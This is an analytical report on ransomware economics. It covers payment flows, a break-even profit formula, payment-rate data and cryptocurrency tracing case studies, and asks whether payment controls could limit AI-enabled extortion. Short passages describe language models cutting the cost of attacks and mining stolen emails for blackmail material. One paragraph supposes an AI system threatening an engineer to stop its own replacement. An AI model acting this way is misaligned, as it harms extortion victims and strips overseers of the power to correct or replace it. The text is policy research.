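# Ransomware payment controls as a precedent for limiting AI-enabled extortion

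## How does digital extortion make money, and where can the payment be stopped?

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays a ransom. The word also covers any extortion that follows a computer break-in, including data-theft extortion, in which criminals copy files without locking anything and demand money not to publish them. Two researchers built a proof of concept in 1996, but ransomware became prominent only in 2013, when the CryptoLocker strain began to collect ransoms in Bitcoin (Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags, *On the Economics of Ransomware*, 2017).

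Cryptocurrency lets a victim pay a stranger in another country almost at once, with no bank in between to refuse or reverse the transfer. Ransomware criminals now use it almost exclusively, according to *Countering Ransomware Financing* (2023), a study by FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Their dependence on it gives governments a way to intervene. Authorities have traced ransoms, sanctioned the businesses that launder them and, in some places, forbidden victims to pay. Language models, the AI systems that write text and code, can now do part of an extortionist's work. Whether the same controls would limit AI-enabled extortion depends on how the money moves and how each control affects the attacker's profit.

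### From break-in to payment

*Mapping the Ransomware Payment Ecosystem* (Brammer, 2022) divides the ransomware business into six steps: attack, negotiation, payment, obfuscation, cash-out and "resourcing", in which the criminals spend the proceeds on further attacks. Different people usually handle different steps. In ransomware as a service, a core team of operators writes the software and runs the payment site, while affiliates break into networks and deploy the software for a share of the ransom. *A Tale of Two Markets* (Oosthoek, Cable and Smaragdakis, 2022) dates this model's rapid rise to 2019.

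An affiliate can get into a network through a phishing email or unpatched software, or can buy access from an initial access broker, a hacker who breaks into networks and sells access to them. The average price of access fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to figures from the security firm Darkweb IQ in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Darkweb IQ attributes the fall to a glut of low-grade access, so $439 is a poor guide to the price of access to a large company.

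Once inside, the affiliate typically copies the valuable files and then encrypts the originals. In double extortion, criminals threaten both to keep the files locked and to publish the copies. A victim with good backups may still pay to keep its data off a leak site, the web page where a group names victims and publishes what it stole. Encryption is becoming less common. *Out of the Crypt*, a review of the 2025 caseload of Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found encryption in 78% of extortion cases, down from near or above 90% previously.

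The attackers then leave a note on the victim's screen explaining how to contact them to negotiate. The best source on this stage is FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), which compiles suspicious-activity reports that financial firms filed with the US Treasury. Of the reports that specified how the attackers communicated with victims, 67% listed a site on the anonymising network Tor and 28% listed email. Some attackers demanded more money after a first payment, and US prosecutors allege that the LockBit group kept copies of data it had promised paying victims it would delete.

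A company that decides to pay rarely has cryptocurrency on hand. Its bank wires ordinary money to an exchange or to an incident-response firm that handles the purchase. An exchange is a business that swaps ordinary money for cryptocurrency, or one cryptocurrency for another. The company or the firm then sends the cryptocurrency to the attacker's address, which works like an account number. The blockchain, a public ledger with identical copies on many computers, shows every sum that each address sends or receives, but not who owns the address.

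Bitcoin accounted for 97% of the payments in FinCEN's data, even though anyone can inspect its ledger. Oosthoek and colleagues attribute its appeal to the number of places that will exchange it. A privacy coin such as Monero, which hides the sender, recipient and amount, appeared in 2% of the reports. A stablecoin is a token whose issuer promises to keep its value equal to that of an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. The issuer can often freeze tokens at a particular address, which may be one reason extortionists avoid stablecoins. FinCEN counted one payment in Tether, the best-known stablecoin, and 3,489 in Bitcoin.

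### From payment to cash

The ransom usually lands in a wallet that the criminals hold themselves, so there is no company that a court could order to freeze the funds. Groups that run ransomware as a service create a new address for almost every victim, which makes payments harder to link. The operators and the affiliate then divide the money. Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023), in *Money Over Morals*, matched chat logs that a Ukrainian researcher leaked from Conti, one of the largest groups, against the blockchain. At 17 of the 32 confirmed Conti ransom addresses, the payment was immediately split into two exact percentages, most often 20% for the operators and 80% for the affiliate. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian National with Developing and Operating LockBit Ransomware* describes the same division at LockBit.

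Laundering starts fast. In the roughly 13,500 payments that Oosthoek and colleagues collected, the service groups typically emptied the receiving address within minutes or hours, so police had little chance of catching the money unless they were already involved when the victim paid. Much of it went to mixers. A mixer pools the coins of many users and pays each of them back from the pool, less a fee, which obscures the link between what went in and what came out. More recently launderers have moved towards cross-chain bridges, services that carry value from one blockchain to another, according to TRM Labs' *New Disruption Opportunities in the Evolving Ransomware Ecosystem*. (TRM Labs sells tracing software.)

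Most criminals eventually need an exchange to turn their cryptocurrency into money they can spend. In most countries an exchange must verify its customers' identities, but Conti's members used such exchanges anyway. Gray and colleagues traced $17.9 million of ransom money to Huobi and $12.6 million to Binance. Both check identities, but smaller illicit exchanges have operated through accounts at both and may have concealed the real customer. Wallets from the leaked chats, many of them used for salaries, sent another $4.3 million to Gemini, a regulated American exchange.

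Ransomware groups use some of their proceeds to fund further attacks. One manager at Conti listed a monthly payroll of $146,294 for about 80 people in a single department. Gray and colleagues identified $31.2 million of expenses and $77.9 million of ransom income. The income figure must be too low, because affiliates took most of every ransom. If Conti had kept a fifth of $77.9 million, it would have had about $15.6 million, less than the $21.9 million it spent on salaries.

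Regulated businesses therefore stand at both ends of the payment chain, and there is very little in between that a government can give orders to. Payments can be highly concentrated at the victim's end. Over 90% of the payments that Gray and colleagues traced to Conti and its predecessor Ryuk came from the exchange Gemini and one unlabelled group of addresses, possibly a trading desk serving a negotiation firm. An authority can stop the money before it leaves the victim's exchange, or wait for it to reach the exchanges where criminals cash out. To stop it in between, the authority generally needs the private key, the secret code that lets the owner of an address spend from it.

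### The attacker's arithmetic

Four quantities determine whether an attempt pays:

- **p**, the payment rate: the share of extorted victims who pay.
- **R**, the ransom that a paying victim hands over.
- **f**, the cash-out loss: the share of the ransom that criminals lose to laundering fees, freezes and seizures.
- **c**, the cost per attempt, which the attacker bears whether or not the victim pays.

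With probability p the attacker receives R, keeps R × (1 − f) of it and has spent c. With probability 1 − p the attacker receives nothing and has still spent c. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives

expected profit per attempt = p × R × (1 − f) − c

Setting profit to zero and solving for p gives the break-even payment rate, below which the average attempt loses money:

break-even payment rate = c / (R × (1 − f))

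The closest published version is Galinkin's model in *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021), which is the same expression without f. An earlier formula in *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) subtracts a cost of handling the money, but as a fixed sum per ransom instead of a share. It also has a separate term for the fixed cost of running the malware, and the model of Laszka and colleagues has one for the fixed cost of developing it. The per-attempt formula includes these fixed costs in c, spread over all the victims, so c falls as a group attacks more of them.

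Galinkin put the cost of an attack at $4,200: $3,000 for ransomware at the top of the market, $400 for access and $800 for a loader, the small program that installs the ransomware. Only 54% of attacks got as far as encrypting anything, so each victim the attacker could extort cost about $7,800. Two estimates from that period put the average ransom at $170,404 and $312,493, which means attackers would break even if 4.6% or 2.5% of those victims paid, respectively. In a survey Galinkin used, 56% of victims paid. The Record gives a rate of 28% for 2025, citing the tracing company Chainalysis. Both rates are far above break-even, so the average attack was very profitable.

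Galinkin's cost estimate is weak because it covers tools but not labour, which Conti's payroll shows is expensive. But the profit margin is wide enough that even a large error would not eliminate it. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that LockBit extracted at least $500 million from more than 2,500 victims, or about $200,000 per victim attacked, including those who did not pay. That average is a rough but direct estimate of p × R, and c would have to be about 25 times Galinkin's figure to equal it.

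Criminals would probably stop before their profit reached zero, since they could earn a living some other way. Affiliates would be affected first, because an affiliate who bears the whole cost and keeps 80% of the ransom has a break-even rate a quarter higher, 5.7% instead of 4.6%. The operators' cut does not count towards f, because the money stays with the criminals. The values of p and R are also linked, since an attacker who demands more will find fewer victims willing to pay. In the model of Laszka and colleagues, a victim pays only if the ransom is no larger than the loss from doing without the data, and good backups reduce that loss.

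### Which term each measure moves

Tracing and exchange blocking are meant to raise f, the share of each ransom that criminals lose while cashing out. Investigators who can follow a ransom may be able to seize it, and launderers who lose access to good exchanges have to pay for worse ones. Because f enters the break-even rate through 1 / (1 − f), the rate rises slowly at first and steeply as f approaches 1. With Galinkin's costs and the lower of the two ransoms, the break-even rate is 4.6% if criminals lose nothing, 5.7% if they lose a fifth of each ransom, 9.1% if they lose half, and 46% if they lose nine-tenths. If 28% of victims pay, criminals would have to lose about 84% of each ransom before the average attempt lost money.

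Payment bans aim to lower p, the share of victims who pay. Expected revenue falls in proportion to p, wherever the criminals live and however well they launder money. But attacks become unprofitable only once p drops below the break-even rate, and on these figures that means persuading or compelling nearly all victims not to pay.

Tracing also raises the risk of arrest, which the formula omits. Galinkin sets aside arrest, indictment and sanctions as well. One could add the risk to c, as the chance of prison multiplied by how much the criminal minds it, but nobody has good numbers for either. Tracing might therefore deter criminals even where it recovers no money, though how much depends on where they live. When the U.S. Department of Justice announced its charges against LockBit's alleged developer, a resident of Voronezh in Russia, two affiliates were already in custody, but the government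 could only offer a reward of up to $10 million for the developer.

Language models mainly lower c, the cost of an attempt. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype that used about $0.70 worth of model time for a complete run, and argues that such automation makes smaller victims worth attacking. The $0.70 excludes the cost of access and infrastructure, but the argument still follows from the formula. At $7,800 an attempt, a $10,000 ransom is profitable only if more than 78% of victims pay. If the cost falls to a tenth of that, the threshold drops to 7.8%. A tenfold fall in c would therefore offset a 90% loss when the attacker cashes out the ransom.

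Models may change p and R too. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, point out that mass-market extortionists make everyone the same threat because studying each victim takes too much human time. A model can read the files and find the secret that each victim would pay most to protect. In a test on half a million Enron emails, the researchers' model found an executive's affair without human help. It also found over 600 passwords, twice as many as a conventional scanning tool. The model's search cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool, but the researchers expected the gap to narrow as models became cheaper.

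### Who wants the money?

This analysis applies to AI-assisted extortion, which a person directs and profits from while a language model does some or most of the work. That person still wants to be paid, so the ransom still has to travel through the chain and every term of the formula still applies. In model-initiated blackmail, an AI system makes a threat for its own ends, without a person having asked for it, and the demand may not involve money. For example, a system might threaten to expose an engineer's secret unless the engineer cancels a plan to replace the system. There would be no ransom to trace and no exchange to block, and the engineer could give in without breaking any payment ban. Payment controls would apply only if the system demanded money, say to rent computers, and had to receive and spend it through businesses that governments can reach.

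## Have ransomware payments fallen?

Ransomware groups took in less money in 2025 than in 2023, their highest-earning year on record, and a smaller share of victims now pays, even though attacks have become more common. The evidence for all of this is partial because few victims admit to an attack, the criminals' lists of victims are partly advertising, and most of the firms that publish figures sell tracing software or security services.

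### Money paid

Chainalysis adds up the cryptocurrency that reaches addresses it has linked to ransomware. Its totals are about $1.23 billion for 2023 and $892 million for 2024. *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (Chainalysis, 2026) puts the 2025 total at $820 million, down 8% from 2024, even though ransomware groups claimed 50% more victims.

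That 8% fall may well disappear, so 2025 is better described as flat than down. Chainalysis keeps linking payments to ransomware long after a year has ended, which raises its totals. It first put 2024 at $813 million and has since added almost 10%. The same growth would take 2025 from $820 million to $900 million, and Chainalysis expects the total to approach or exceed that figure. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* points out that a total of $900 million would turn the fall into a rise of just under 1%. Chainalysis's first totals for the two years, $813 million and $820 million, also show a rise of about 1%.

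Earlier revisions were larger. Chainalysis raised its 2022 figure by 24%, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*, and has added about 12% to its first estimate for 2023. But revisions of that size would not erase the fall since 2023, because the 2025 total would have to grow by half to match 2023's.

| Year | Chainalysis, first estimate | Chainalysis, later estimate | FinCEN, by date of incident |
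|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about $457 million | $567 million | about $620 million |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | about $1.23 billion | about $1.1 billion |
| 2024 | $813 million | $892 million | about $734 million |
| 2025 | $820 million | may pass $900 million | no figure |

(The first estimate for 2022 and FinCEN's figure for that year are back-calculated from published percentage changes.)

Payments have dropped before and then recovered. IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that's not the whole story* gives the Chainalysis total for 2022 as $567 million, down $416 million (42%) from 2021. Within a year, payments had reached a new record. Even the unrevised total for 2025 is well above the 2022 total.

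The best check on Chainalysis's figures is the set of suspicious-activity reports compiled by FinCEN, part of the US Treasury, because the banks and exchanges that file them don't have to guess who owns an address. FinCEN found that payments fell by a third in 2024, from about $1.1 billion to $734 million. Chainalysis uses a quite different method, and its figures imply a similar fall of 27% that year.

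FinCEN's data have faults too. They include attempted payments as well as completed ones, and some reports amend earlier ones. In 176 of the 7,395 reports, the victim paid nothing. FinCEN also stopped collecting data on 1 February 2025, so it probably missed some incidents from late 2024, which would exaggerate that year's fall. The yearly figures are also hard to reconcile with the total. A 77% rise to $1.1 billion in 2023 implies about $620 million in 2022, which brings the three-year total to roughly $2.45 billion, but FinCEN describes it only as "more than $2.1 billion".

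The number of reported incidents fell only slightly in 2024, from 1,512 to 1,476. Most of these victims paid or tried to, since banks usually file these reports in response to a payment. The average per incident fell from about $730,000 in 2023 to $500,000 in 2024, but the median payment fell much less, from $175,000 to $155,257. So about as many victims were paying, the typical victim was paying nearly as much, and the decline came from the handful of enormous ransoms. One group, ALPHV/BlackCat, accounts for $395 million of FinCEN's three-year total, and its average of $1.1 million per incident was more than four times its median.

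### How wrong could the totals be?

To estimate criminal income from the blockchain, analysts start with a few addresses that have received ransoms. They usually then apply address clustering, which uses transaction patterns to infer that several addresses belong to one owner. Finally, they add up the deposits and try to remove any that were not ransoms. *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (Gomez, van Liebergen and Caballero, 2023) measured how much each step affects the estimate.

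Gomez and colleagues began with the 2013 strain CryptoLocker, whose income five earlier studies had put at anywhere from $310,000 to $1.1 million. They kept the date and the two starting addresses the same and changed only the estimation method. Direct deposits to those two addresses came to $12,532. Clustering found hundreds more addresses and raised the estimate to $528,046. Excluding deposits of the wrong size or date lowered it to about $310,000.

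Then they added two more starting addresses from one of the earlier studies, and the clustering method produced an estimate of $26 billion in ransom payments. One of the new addresses was a customer's wallet at an exchange, and the method had counted other customers' money as ransom. The other belonged to another huge, spurious cluster. Proper filtering brought the estimate back to about $313,000. The unfiltered estimate was more than 80,000 times as high, although researchers commonly assume that blockchain estimates are too low.

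Missing addresses cause the opposite error, an undercount. Clustering found no new addresses for 40% of the 141 criminal groups in the study, probably because many criminals know how it works and move their money in ways that defeat it. To find out how much money missing addresses can leave uncounted, the researchers studied DeadBolt, which attacked network storage devices and asked each victim for about $1,100. Using two services that scan the internet for infected devices, they found 34 addresses that had received ransom payments, totaling $63,000. But DeadBolt's operators delivered each decryption key by writing it into the blockchain, which left a distinctive trace. By searching for that trace, the researchers found what may be nearly all the payments, totaling $2.47 million, or 39 times the first estimate.

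Conti is a less extreme example. Gomez and colleagues estimated its income at $18.9 million from public lists of addresses, while Gray and colleagues, who had the leaked chats, found $77.9 million.

Chainalysis has its own database and presumably knows many more addresses than academics do, so multiplying its totals by 39, or by four, would be a mistake. Outsiders can't check what share of payments it sees, but if that share were 70% every year, its totals would be too low and the percentage changes would still be right. Coverage may well be worse for recent years, because the market has split into many small groups and an investigator starts with no known addresses for a new one. That would make the latest total too low until it is revised, and Chainalysis has revised its totals for 2022, 2023 and 2024 upward.

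I estimate that ransomware payments fell by between a quarter and a third from 2023 to 2025, with nearly all of the drop in 2024. There is no annual total for 2026 yet.

### The share of victims who pay

Coveware, which handles extortion cases for victims, has the most useful series because it reports every quarter on its own cases, including those in which the victim doesn't pay. In the third quarter of 2025, 23% of its clients paid, a record low at the time, according to Security Affairs' *Ransomware payments hit record low*. The rate fell to a new low in the second quarter of 2026 and then rose slightly. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that "nearly 80%" of incidents in the third quarter ended without a payment, so a little over a fifth of victims paid.

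The security firm GuidePoint reports almost the same rate from far fewer cases. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reports that GuidePoint handled 29 negotiations in the third quarter of 2026 and six of the clients paid (just under 21%), compared with nine of 18 (50%) a year earlier. With a sample this small, the true rate for the 2026 quarter could be anywhere from about 10% to 38%. GuidePoint warns that its cases skew towards severe attacks, in which victims are more likely to consider paying, and that many of its clients have insurance.

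Surveys give a much higher figure. *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), by the security company Sophos, surveyed 2,158 IT and security managers whose organisations had suffered an attack in the past year. Of the organisations whose data the attackers had encrypted, 48% paid. Sophos reports a four-year average of about 50%, so this group shows no clear decline.

Much of the gap comes from the rates' different denominators. Attackers encrypted data in 56% of the attacks in the survey. If 48% of those victims paid, that is about 27% of all the organisations attacked, before adding any that paid over stolen data alone. Coveware's rate covers every kind of extortion, including cases where criminals only stole data. Those cases lower the rate because encryption "has always been a more effective lever", according to Coveware's *Why Zero Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns Are Losing Their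 Bite* (2026). The overall payment rate can therefore fall because criminals encrypt less often, even if victims with encrypted files pay as often as before.

Chainalysis's payment rate is harder to interpret. *Computing* reports it as 78.9% in 2022, 72.2% in 2023, 63.8% in 2024 and 28% in 2025. Victims are unlikely to have changed their behaviour that much in one year. Chainalysis says only that the rate "potentially" reached 28%, and it does not explain the calculation. It links the low rate to the jump in victims that groups claimed on their leak sites. Leak-site counts are a poor basis for a payment rate, because groups often remove victims who pay, or never list them.

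Suppose groups attack 1,000 organisations, 400 pay, and the groups list the other 600. Dividing payments by listings gives 67%, but the true rate is 40%. The next year the groups again attack 1,000 organisations, but 250 pay, so they list 750. The calculated rate halves to 33%, while the true rate falls from 40% to 25%. Attacks also appear to have risen by a quarter, though their number has not changed.

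Adding the payers back into the denominator does not solve the problem, because groups don't list every other victim exactly once. The incident-response firm Arete told Chainalysis that several groups had reposted old victims or copied names from rival sites. Each false or repeated listing makes the payment rate look lower. Mass data theft can have a similar effect, even though the victims are real. Hinton describes a campaign in which the group Clop named about 71 victims, mostly after stealing engineering files, and GuidePoint has not confirmed any payments. A campaign like that takes criminals little effort and adds dozens of non-payers to the count.

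The sources disagree about the size of a typical payment for similar reasons.

| Source and period | Whose payments | Share that paid | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, 2025 | Anyone who paid an address it has linked to ransomware | 28%, "potentially" | $59,556 |
| FinCEN, 2024 | Payments that US financial firms reported | no figure | $155,257 |
| Coveware, Q3 2026 | Its own clients | just over 20% | $400,000 |
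| Sophos, 2026 | Organisations in a survey | 48% of those with encrypted data | $769,000 |

Chainalysis's median is less than a sixth of Coveware's. The dates differ, but that is not the main reason, because a gap also appears within a single year. For 2024, Chainalysis's median was $12,738 and FinCEN's was twelve times as high. Chainalysis can count the owner of a small business who sends $1,000 to unlock a storage device and tells nobody. Such a person is unlikely to hire a negotiator, and so never becomes one of Coveware's cases. In the second quarter of 2026, three-quarters of those cases involved companies with 11 to 10,000 employees, and another 19% involved larger ones, according to Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review* (2026). (Veeam owns Coveware.)

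The median also depends on which ransomware strains are in the sample. In FinCEN's data the median was $32,500 for Phobos and $411,283 for Hive, so a sample with a larger share of Phobos victims will have a lower median. For the same reason, the 368% rise in Chainalysis's median in 2025 does not show that ransoms more than quadrupled. If a strain that collects thousands of very small payments disappears, the median rises sharply even when no victim pays more.

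Coveware's sample is more consistent, and its median payment shows no trend. The median was $400,000 in the second quarter of 2025, according to ITPro's *Average ransom payment doubles in a single quarter*, and fell to $140,000 in the third. A year later it rose from $150,000 to $400,000.

Averages are even less reliable. In the second quarter of 2026 the average payment nearly tripled to $1,880,612 while the median halved. Coveware's *Adverse Cyber Extortions Are More Common Than Commonly Advised* (2026) attributes this to a few very large payments, especially from law firms whose confidential files a group called Silent Ransom had stolen. In the third quarter the average dropped to $1,025,278. *From ransoms to ruin* (Ramjee and Leverett, 2025) explains that such swings are normal because ransom payments have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large values are rare but far more common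 than under a bell curve. It cites earlier work which found that the tail may be so heavy that the average never settles, however many payments one collects.

The share of victims who pay has probably fallen, and a reasonable estimate for all kinds of extortion is between a fifth and a third. Coveware's series is the main evidence for this. The evidence of a fall is much weaker for victims with encrypted files, about half of whom still pay. Even a payment rate of 20% is more than four times the break-even rate of 4.6% implied by Galinkin's costs.

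### The number of attacks

Four counts of leak-site victims for the third quarter of 2026 fall within 8% of each other. Check Point Research counted 2,830, a quarterly record (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*), up from 2,139 in the second quarter (Check Point Research, 2026, *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026*). Comparitech, a website that reviews security products, counted 2,627, also a record and 61% more than a year earlier (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*). GuidePoint counted 2,760, a rise of 75%. Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) gives a count of 2,798.

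This agreement is limited evidence that the counts are accurate, because all four firms are reading the same websites. If the criminals lie, every count is wrong in the same way. Victims had confirmed only 247 of Comparitech's 2,627 attacks. Many of the others are surely real, since companies have good reasons to keep quiet, but some listings do not represent a new attack. In July a group called DeadLock posted most of its victims in a single batch, and they appear to have been older cases. One break-in can also produce several listings. After the South African technology company MIP Holdings paid to have its stolen data deleted, the group responsible began listing MIP's clients to extort them too.

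Falling payment rates inflate the leak-site counts further. A speaker quoted in SANS's *Are Ransomware Victims Paying Less?* pointed out that a rise in posts may mean that more victims are refusing to pay. If the payment rate fell from 63.8% to 28% in 2025, as Chainalysis's figures suggest, the share of victims who did not pay doubled, from 36% to 72%. If groups listed every non-payer, posts would have doubled with no increase in attacks, but they rose by only 50%. On that assumption, attacks fell by a quarter, which I doubt. More likely, the payment rate fell by much less than Chainalysis's figures suggest.

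This explanation does not work for 2026. Coveware's payment rate fell from 23% to a little over 20% in the year to the third quarter, so the share of victims who did not pay rose only from 77% to almost 80%. That would increase listings by about 4%, whereas they actually rose by at least 61%. GuidePoint's rates would account for most of the increase, but they are based on the choices of 47 clients.

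Evidence from outside leak sites also points to an increase. Beazley Security, which responds to incidents for cyber insurance holders and other clients, received 38% more ransomware reports in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and every month of the third quarter had more reports than any month of the second. Growth in its customer base could explain part of the rise, but leak-site counts also rose by 21% to 32% over the same three months, which is reasonably consistent with Beazley's figure. Attacks almost certainly increased a lot in 2026. They likely increased in 2025 too, though probably by less than the 50% rise in claims.

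Criminals as a group earned about as much from ransomware in 2025 as in 2024, but they did so by attacking more often, so the average income per attack, p × R in the attacker's arithmetic, must have fallen. On Chainalysis's first estimates for the two years, income per claimed victim fell by about a third. The fall would still be about a fifth if the 2025 total eventually reaches $900 million, against the revised $892 million for 2024, and only half of the extra claims were new attacks.

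## What has tracing cryptocurrency achieved?

Tracing works well for measuring ransomware, and Chainalysis could not publish its totals without it. It has been much less useful for recovering money. Investigators can follow a ransom for months and still be unable to seize it. Criminals also still demand Bitcoin, even though anyone can trace it.

### Following one ransom

Suppose a clinic pays 10 bitcoins to an address, A, that its attackers gave it, and then calls the police. The police look up A on the blockchain and find two transactions (leaving out fees):

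| | Paid from | Paid to |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction 1 | the clinic | A (10) |
| Transaction 2 | A (10) and B (4) | C (13) and D (1) |

Transaction 2 spends coins from A and B together. Spending from an address requires its private key, so one person probably held both keys. Analysts therefore assign A and B to the same owner. This inference, called the multi-input rule, is the basis of address clustering. The police now have a new lead, because the 4 bitcoins at B may be another victim's ransom.

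The rule fails when several people's coins go into one transaction. Some privacy tools combine strangers' payments to defeat it, and exchanges pool their customers' coins, which inflated one estimate of CryptoLocker's income to $26 billion. Even a correct cluster can belong to several people. In Conti's leaked chats, Gray and colleagues found two groups of four members whose addresses paid into the same transactions, probably because each group shared a wallet.

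The police then work out which of C and D received the change. A bitcoin sender has to spend each sum received as a whole, like a banknote, and wallet software usually returns what is left over to a new address that the sender controls. If D has never appeared before and C has received many payments, D probably received the change, so the police add it to the criminals' cluster and watch it.

Ransomware makes it harder to guess which address in a transaction receives the sender's change. When operators and an affiliate divide a ransom, the transaction may pay two new addresses, one for each party. An analyst who mistakes the operators' 20% share for change will treat the operators and the affiliate as one party. A round percentage is a useful warning that the payment may be a split, since change is rarely a round share of the total.

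That leaves C. Tracing companies keep databases that link addresses to businesses. One company, Crystal, builds its labels partly by clustering and partly by collecting addresses from forums and other websites, according to Oosthoek and colleagues. Suppose C is labelled as belonging to an exchange. The public trail ends there, because the exchange records its customers' holdings on its own books. The police send the exchange a subpoena or a warrant, and it hands over the name, identity documents and login records of the customer whose account received the 13 bitcoins.

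The label could be wrong, though, or the exchange might never have checked the customer's identity. The account might belong to a smaller exchange trading on behalf of its own customers, or to someone who rented out their name. An exchange in an uncooperative country can ignore the request.

Real trails are also longer than this one, and the coins may have changed owners at every hop. If the assumption that the criminal still owns them has a 90% chance of being right at each hop, that chance falls to 59% after five. Oosthoek and colleagues therefore analysed only the first hop. Adding up everything that leaves a suspicious address can give very large totals. American financial firms reported $590 million of suspected ransomware activity in the first half of 2021, but the 177 addresses that FinCEN examined had sent out $5.2 billion "potentially tied" to ransomware, according to Davis Wright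 Tremaine's *FinCEN Releases New Report on Ransomware Trends* (2021).

### What researchers have traced

Academics have had to build their own lists of ransom addresses because the tracing companies keep theirs private. Oosthoek and colleagues ran Ransomwhere, a public database that accepts reports from victims and asks for evidence such as a screenshot of the ransom demand. Their study covered 7,321 addresses, which had received 13,497 payments worth $101 million.

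The coverage was narrower than the number of addresses suggests. About 7,000 of them belonged to a single strain, Locky, which earned $8.1 million. Most of the money went to the 198 addresses that members of the public had reported. The 16 groups that ran ransomware as a service took $95.7 million, while 71 older-style gangs, which typically attacked single devices for a fixed price, took $5.5 million.

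The service groups mostly sent their money straight to mixers and fraudulent exchanges. The older gangs had no clear laundering strategy and more often used services that keep records of their users. Oosthoek and colleagues concluded that police have a better chance of recovering money from the older gangs. However, the older gangs' ransoms are usually too small to justify the effort.

Gray and colleagues had a better starting point in the Conti leak. They extracted 666 Bitcoin addresses from the group's chats and read the ten messages before and after each one to work out its purpose. Only five were ransom addresses, because members mainly used the chats to ask for wages and expenses. So the researchers worked backwards from the leaked addresses, looking for any address that had sent money towards a leaked one and had split its funds by an exact multiple of 5%. The address also had to have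 received over 99% of its money from either a low-risk exchange or the unlabelled group of addresses that paid many of Conti's ransoms.

This search found 75 more addresses, which had received $83.9 million. It raised the publicly traceable income of Conti and its predecessor Ryuk from about $17 million to $104.4 million. Chainalysis had attributed $180 million to Conti in 2021 alone, so even researchers who had the gang's own messages found much less than the full amount.

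The unlabelled group was itself useful. Cable, Gray and McCoy (2024) reasoned in *Showing the Receipts* that negotiators who pay on behalf of victims have little reason to hide their tracks before a payment, whereas criminals hide theirs afterwards. They found that 41% of the payments to service groups recorded by Ransomwhere came from two linked clusters, probably a negotiator and the trading desk that supplied its bitcoins.

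The two clusters were small enough for the researchers to check every address the clusters had paid. They kept addresses that had received at least one bitcoin in no more than five transactions, which fits a service group's habit of using one address per victim. Each address also had to have either sent money to a known ransomware address, or sent money to the same place as one and split its funds the way ransomware groups do. That left 541 addresses, 465 of them new to the public record, with $516 million in total. A looser search, outward from known ransom addresses, added 256 more. With Ransomwhere's existing entries, the dataset came to 1,013 addresses and $917 million, about a quarter of the $3.8 billion that Chainalysis had counted since 2019.

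Cable and colleagues checked the results by looking up every address in data from a second tracing company, which they had not used in the search. Of the 1,013 addresses, 94% had sent at least some money to destinations that the company considered high-risk. Only eight had sent most of their money to low-risk destinations.

This is good evidence but not independent proof, because the search had selected addresses for their links to ransomware. The results of the looser search are less certain, since only 58% of those addresses had sent anything to a destination that the second company labelled as ransomware, compared with 76% of the new addresses from the negotiator's clusters.

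The method may also have stopped working once it became public. Both clusters went quiet during 2023, and Cable and colleagues suggest that the negotiator may have changed its methods after the Conti study drew attention to them. The clusters may instead have gone quiet because of an ordinary business closure, since some tracing tools link them to Genesis Global Trading, which closed its trading desk that September. The dataset contains few payments from 2023 and cannot help explain the fall in 2024.

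Tracing can also show when a gang has changed its name. Cable and colleagues measured how much of different groups' money ended up in the same places, and found heavy overlap among Conti, Ryuk, Black Basta, Royal and Akira. A victim deciding whether to pay needs to know this, because a new name may hide a group under sanctions.

### The Colonial Pipeline ransom

The best-known recovery began on 7 May 2021, when Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, told the FBI that a group called DarkSide had attacked its network. The company shut down part of its infrastructure. The next day it paid about 75 bitcoins, then worth $4.3 million, and gave the FBI the address it had been told to send them to.

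According to an FBI affidavit supporting an application for a seizure warrant (FBI, 2021), within a day the coins had passed through two more addresses and then been divided into 63.75 and 11.25 bitcoins. This is an exact split of 85% to 15%. The tracing company Elliptic concluded that the larger share went to the affiliate and the smaller to DarkSide's developer (Krebs on Security, 2021).

On 9 May, 63.7 of the affiliate's bitcoins moved again, to an address that a public search tool grouped with at least 23 others in one wallet. On 27 May somebody transferred 69.6 bitcoins from that wallet, including the 63.7, to a new address, where they stayed. On 7 June a judge in California approved the seizure of the 63.7 bitcoins, and the Department of Justice announced that it had taken them.

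The bitcoins the FBI recovered were worth about $2.3 million at the time. They made up 85% of the bitcoins paid but only about half of the ransom's original dollar value, because the price of Bitcoin had fallen since the payment, according to Crowdfund Insider's *CipherTrace Shares Report on Blockchain Analysis*.

Anyone with an internet connection could have done most of the tracing, but moving the coins required the private key. The affidavit states that the FBI in Northern California had the key, but not how the FBI got it. Nicholas Weaver, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Krebs that the phrase about obtaining the key was "doing a lot of work". Motherboard's *How Did the Feds Seize the Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Bitcoins* notes that the warrant gave the property's location as Northern California, so the FBI may have served a warrant on a company there. An informant or a hacked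 computer would explain equally well how the FBI got the key.

Investigators also traced the rest of the ransom, but they did not have the key needed to seize it. Elliptic followed the developer's 11.3 bitcoins to a wallet that DarkSide controlled, where they remained publicly visible for more than five months. According to CoinDesk (2021), the money began to move on 21 October, shortly after a US-led operation forced the allied group REvil offline.

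### How much have governments recovered?

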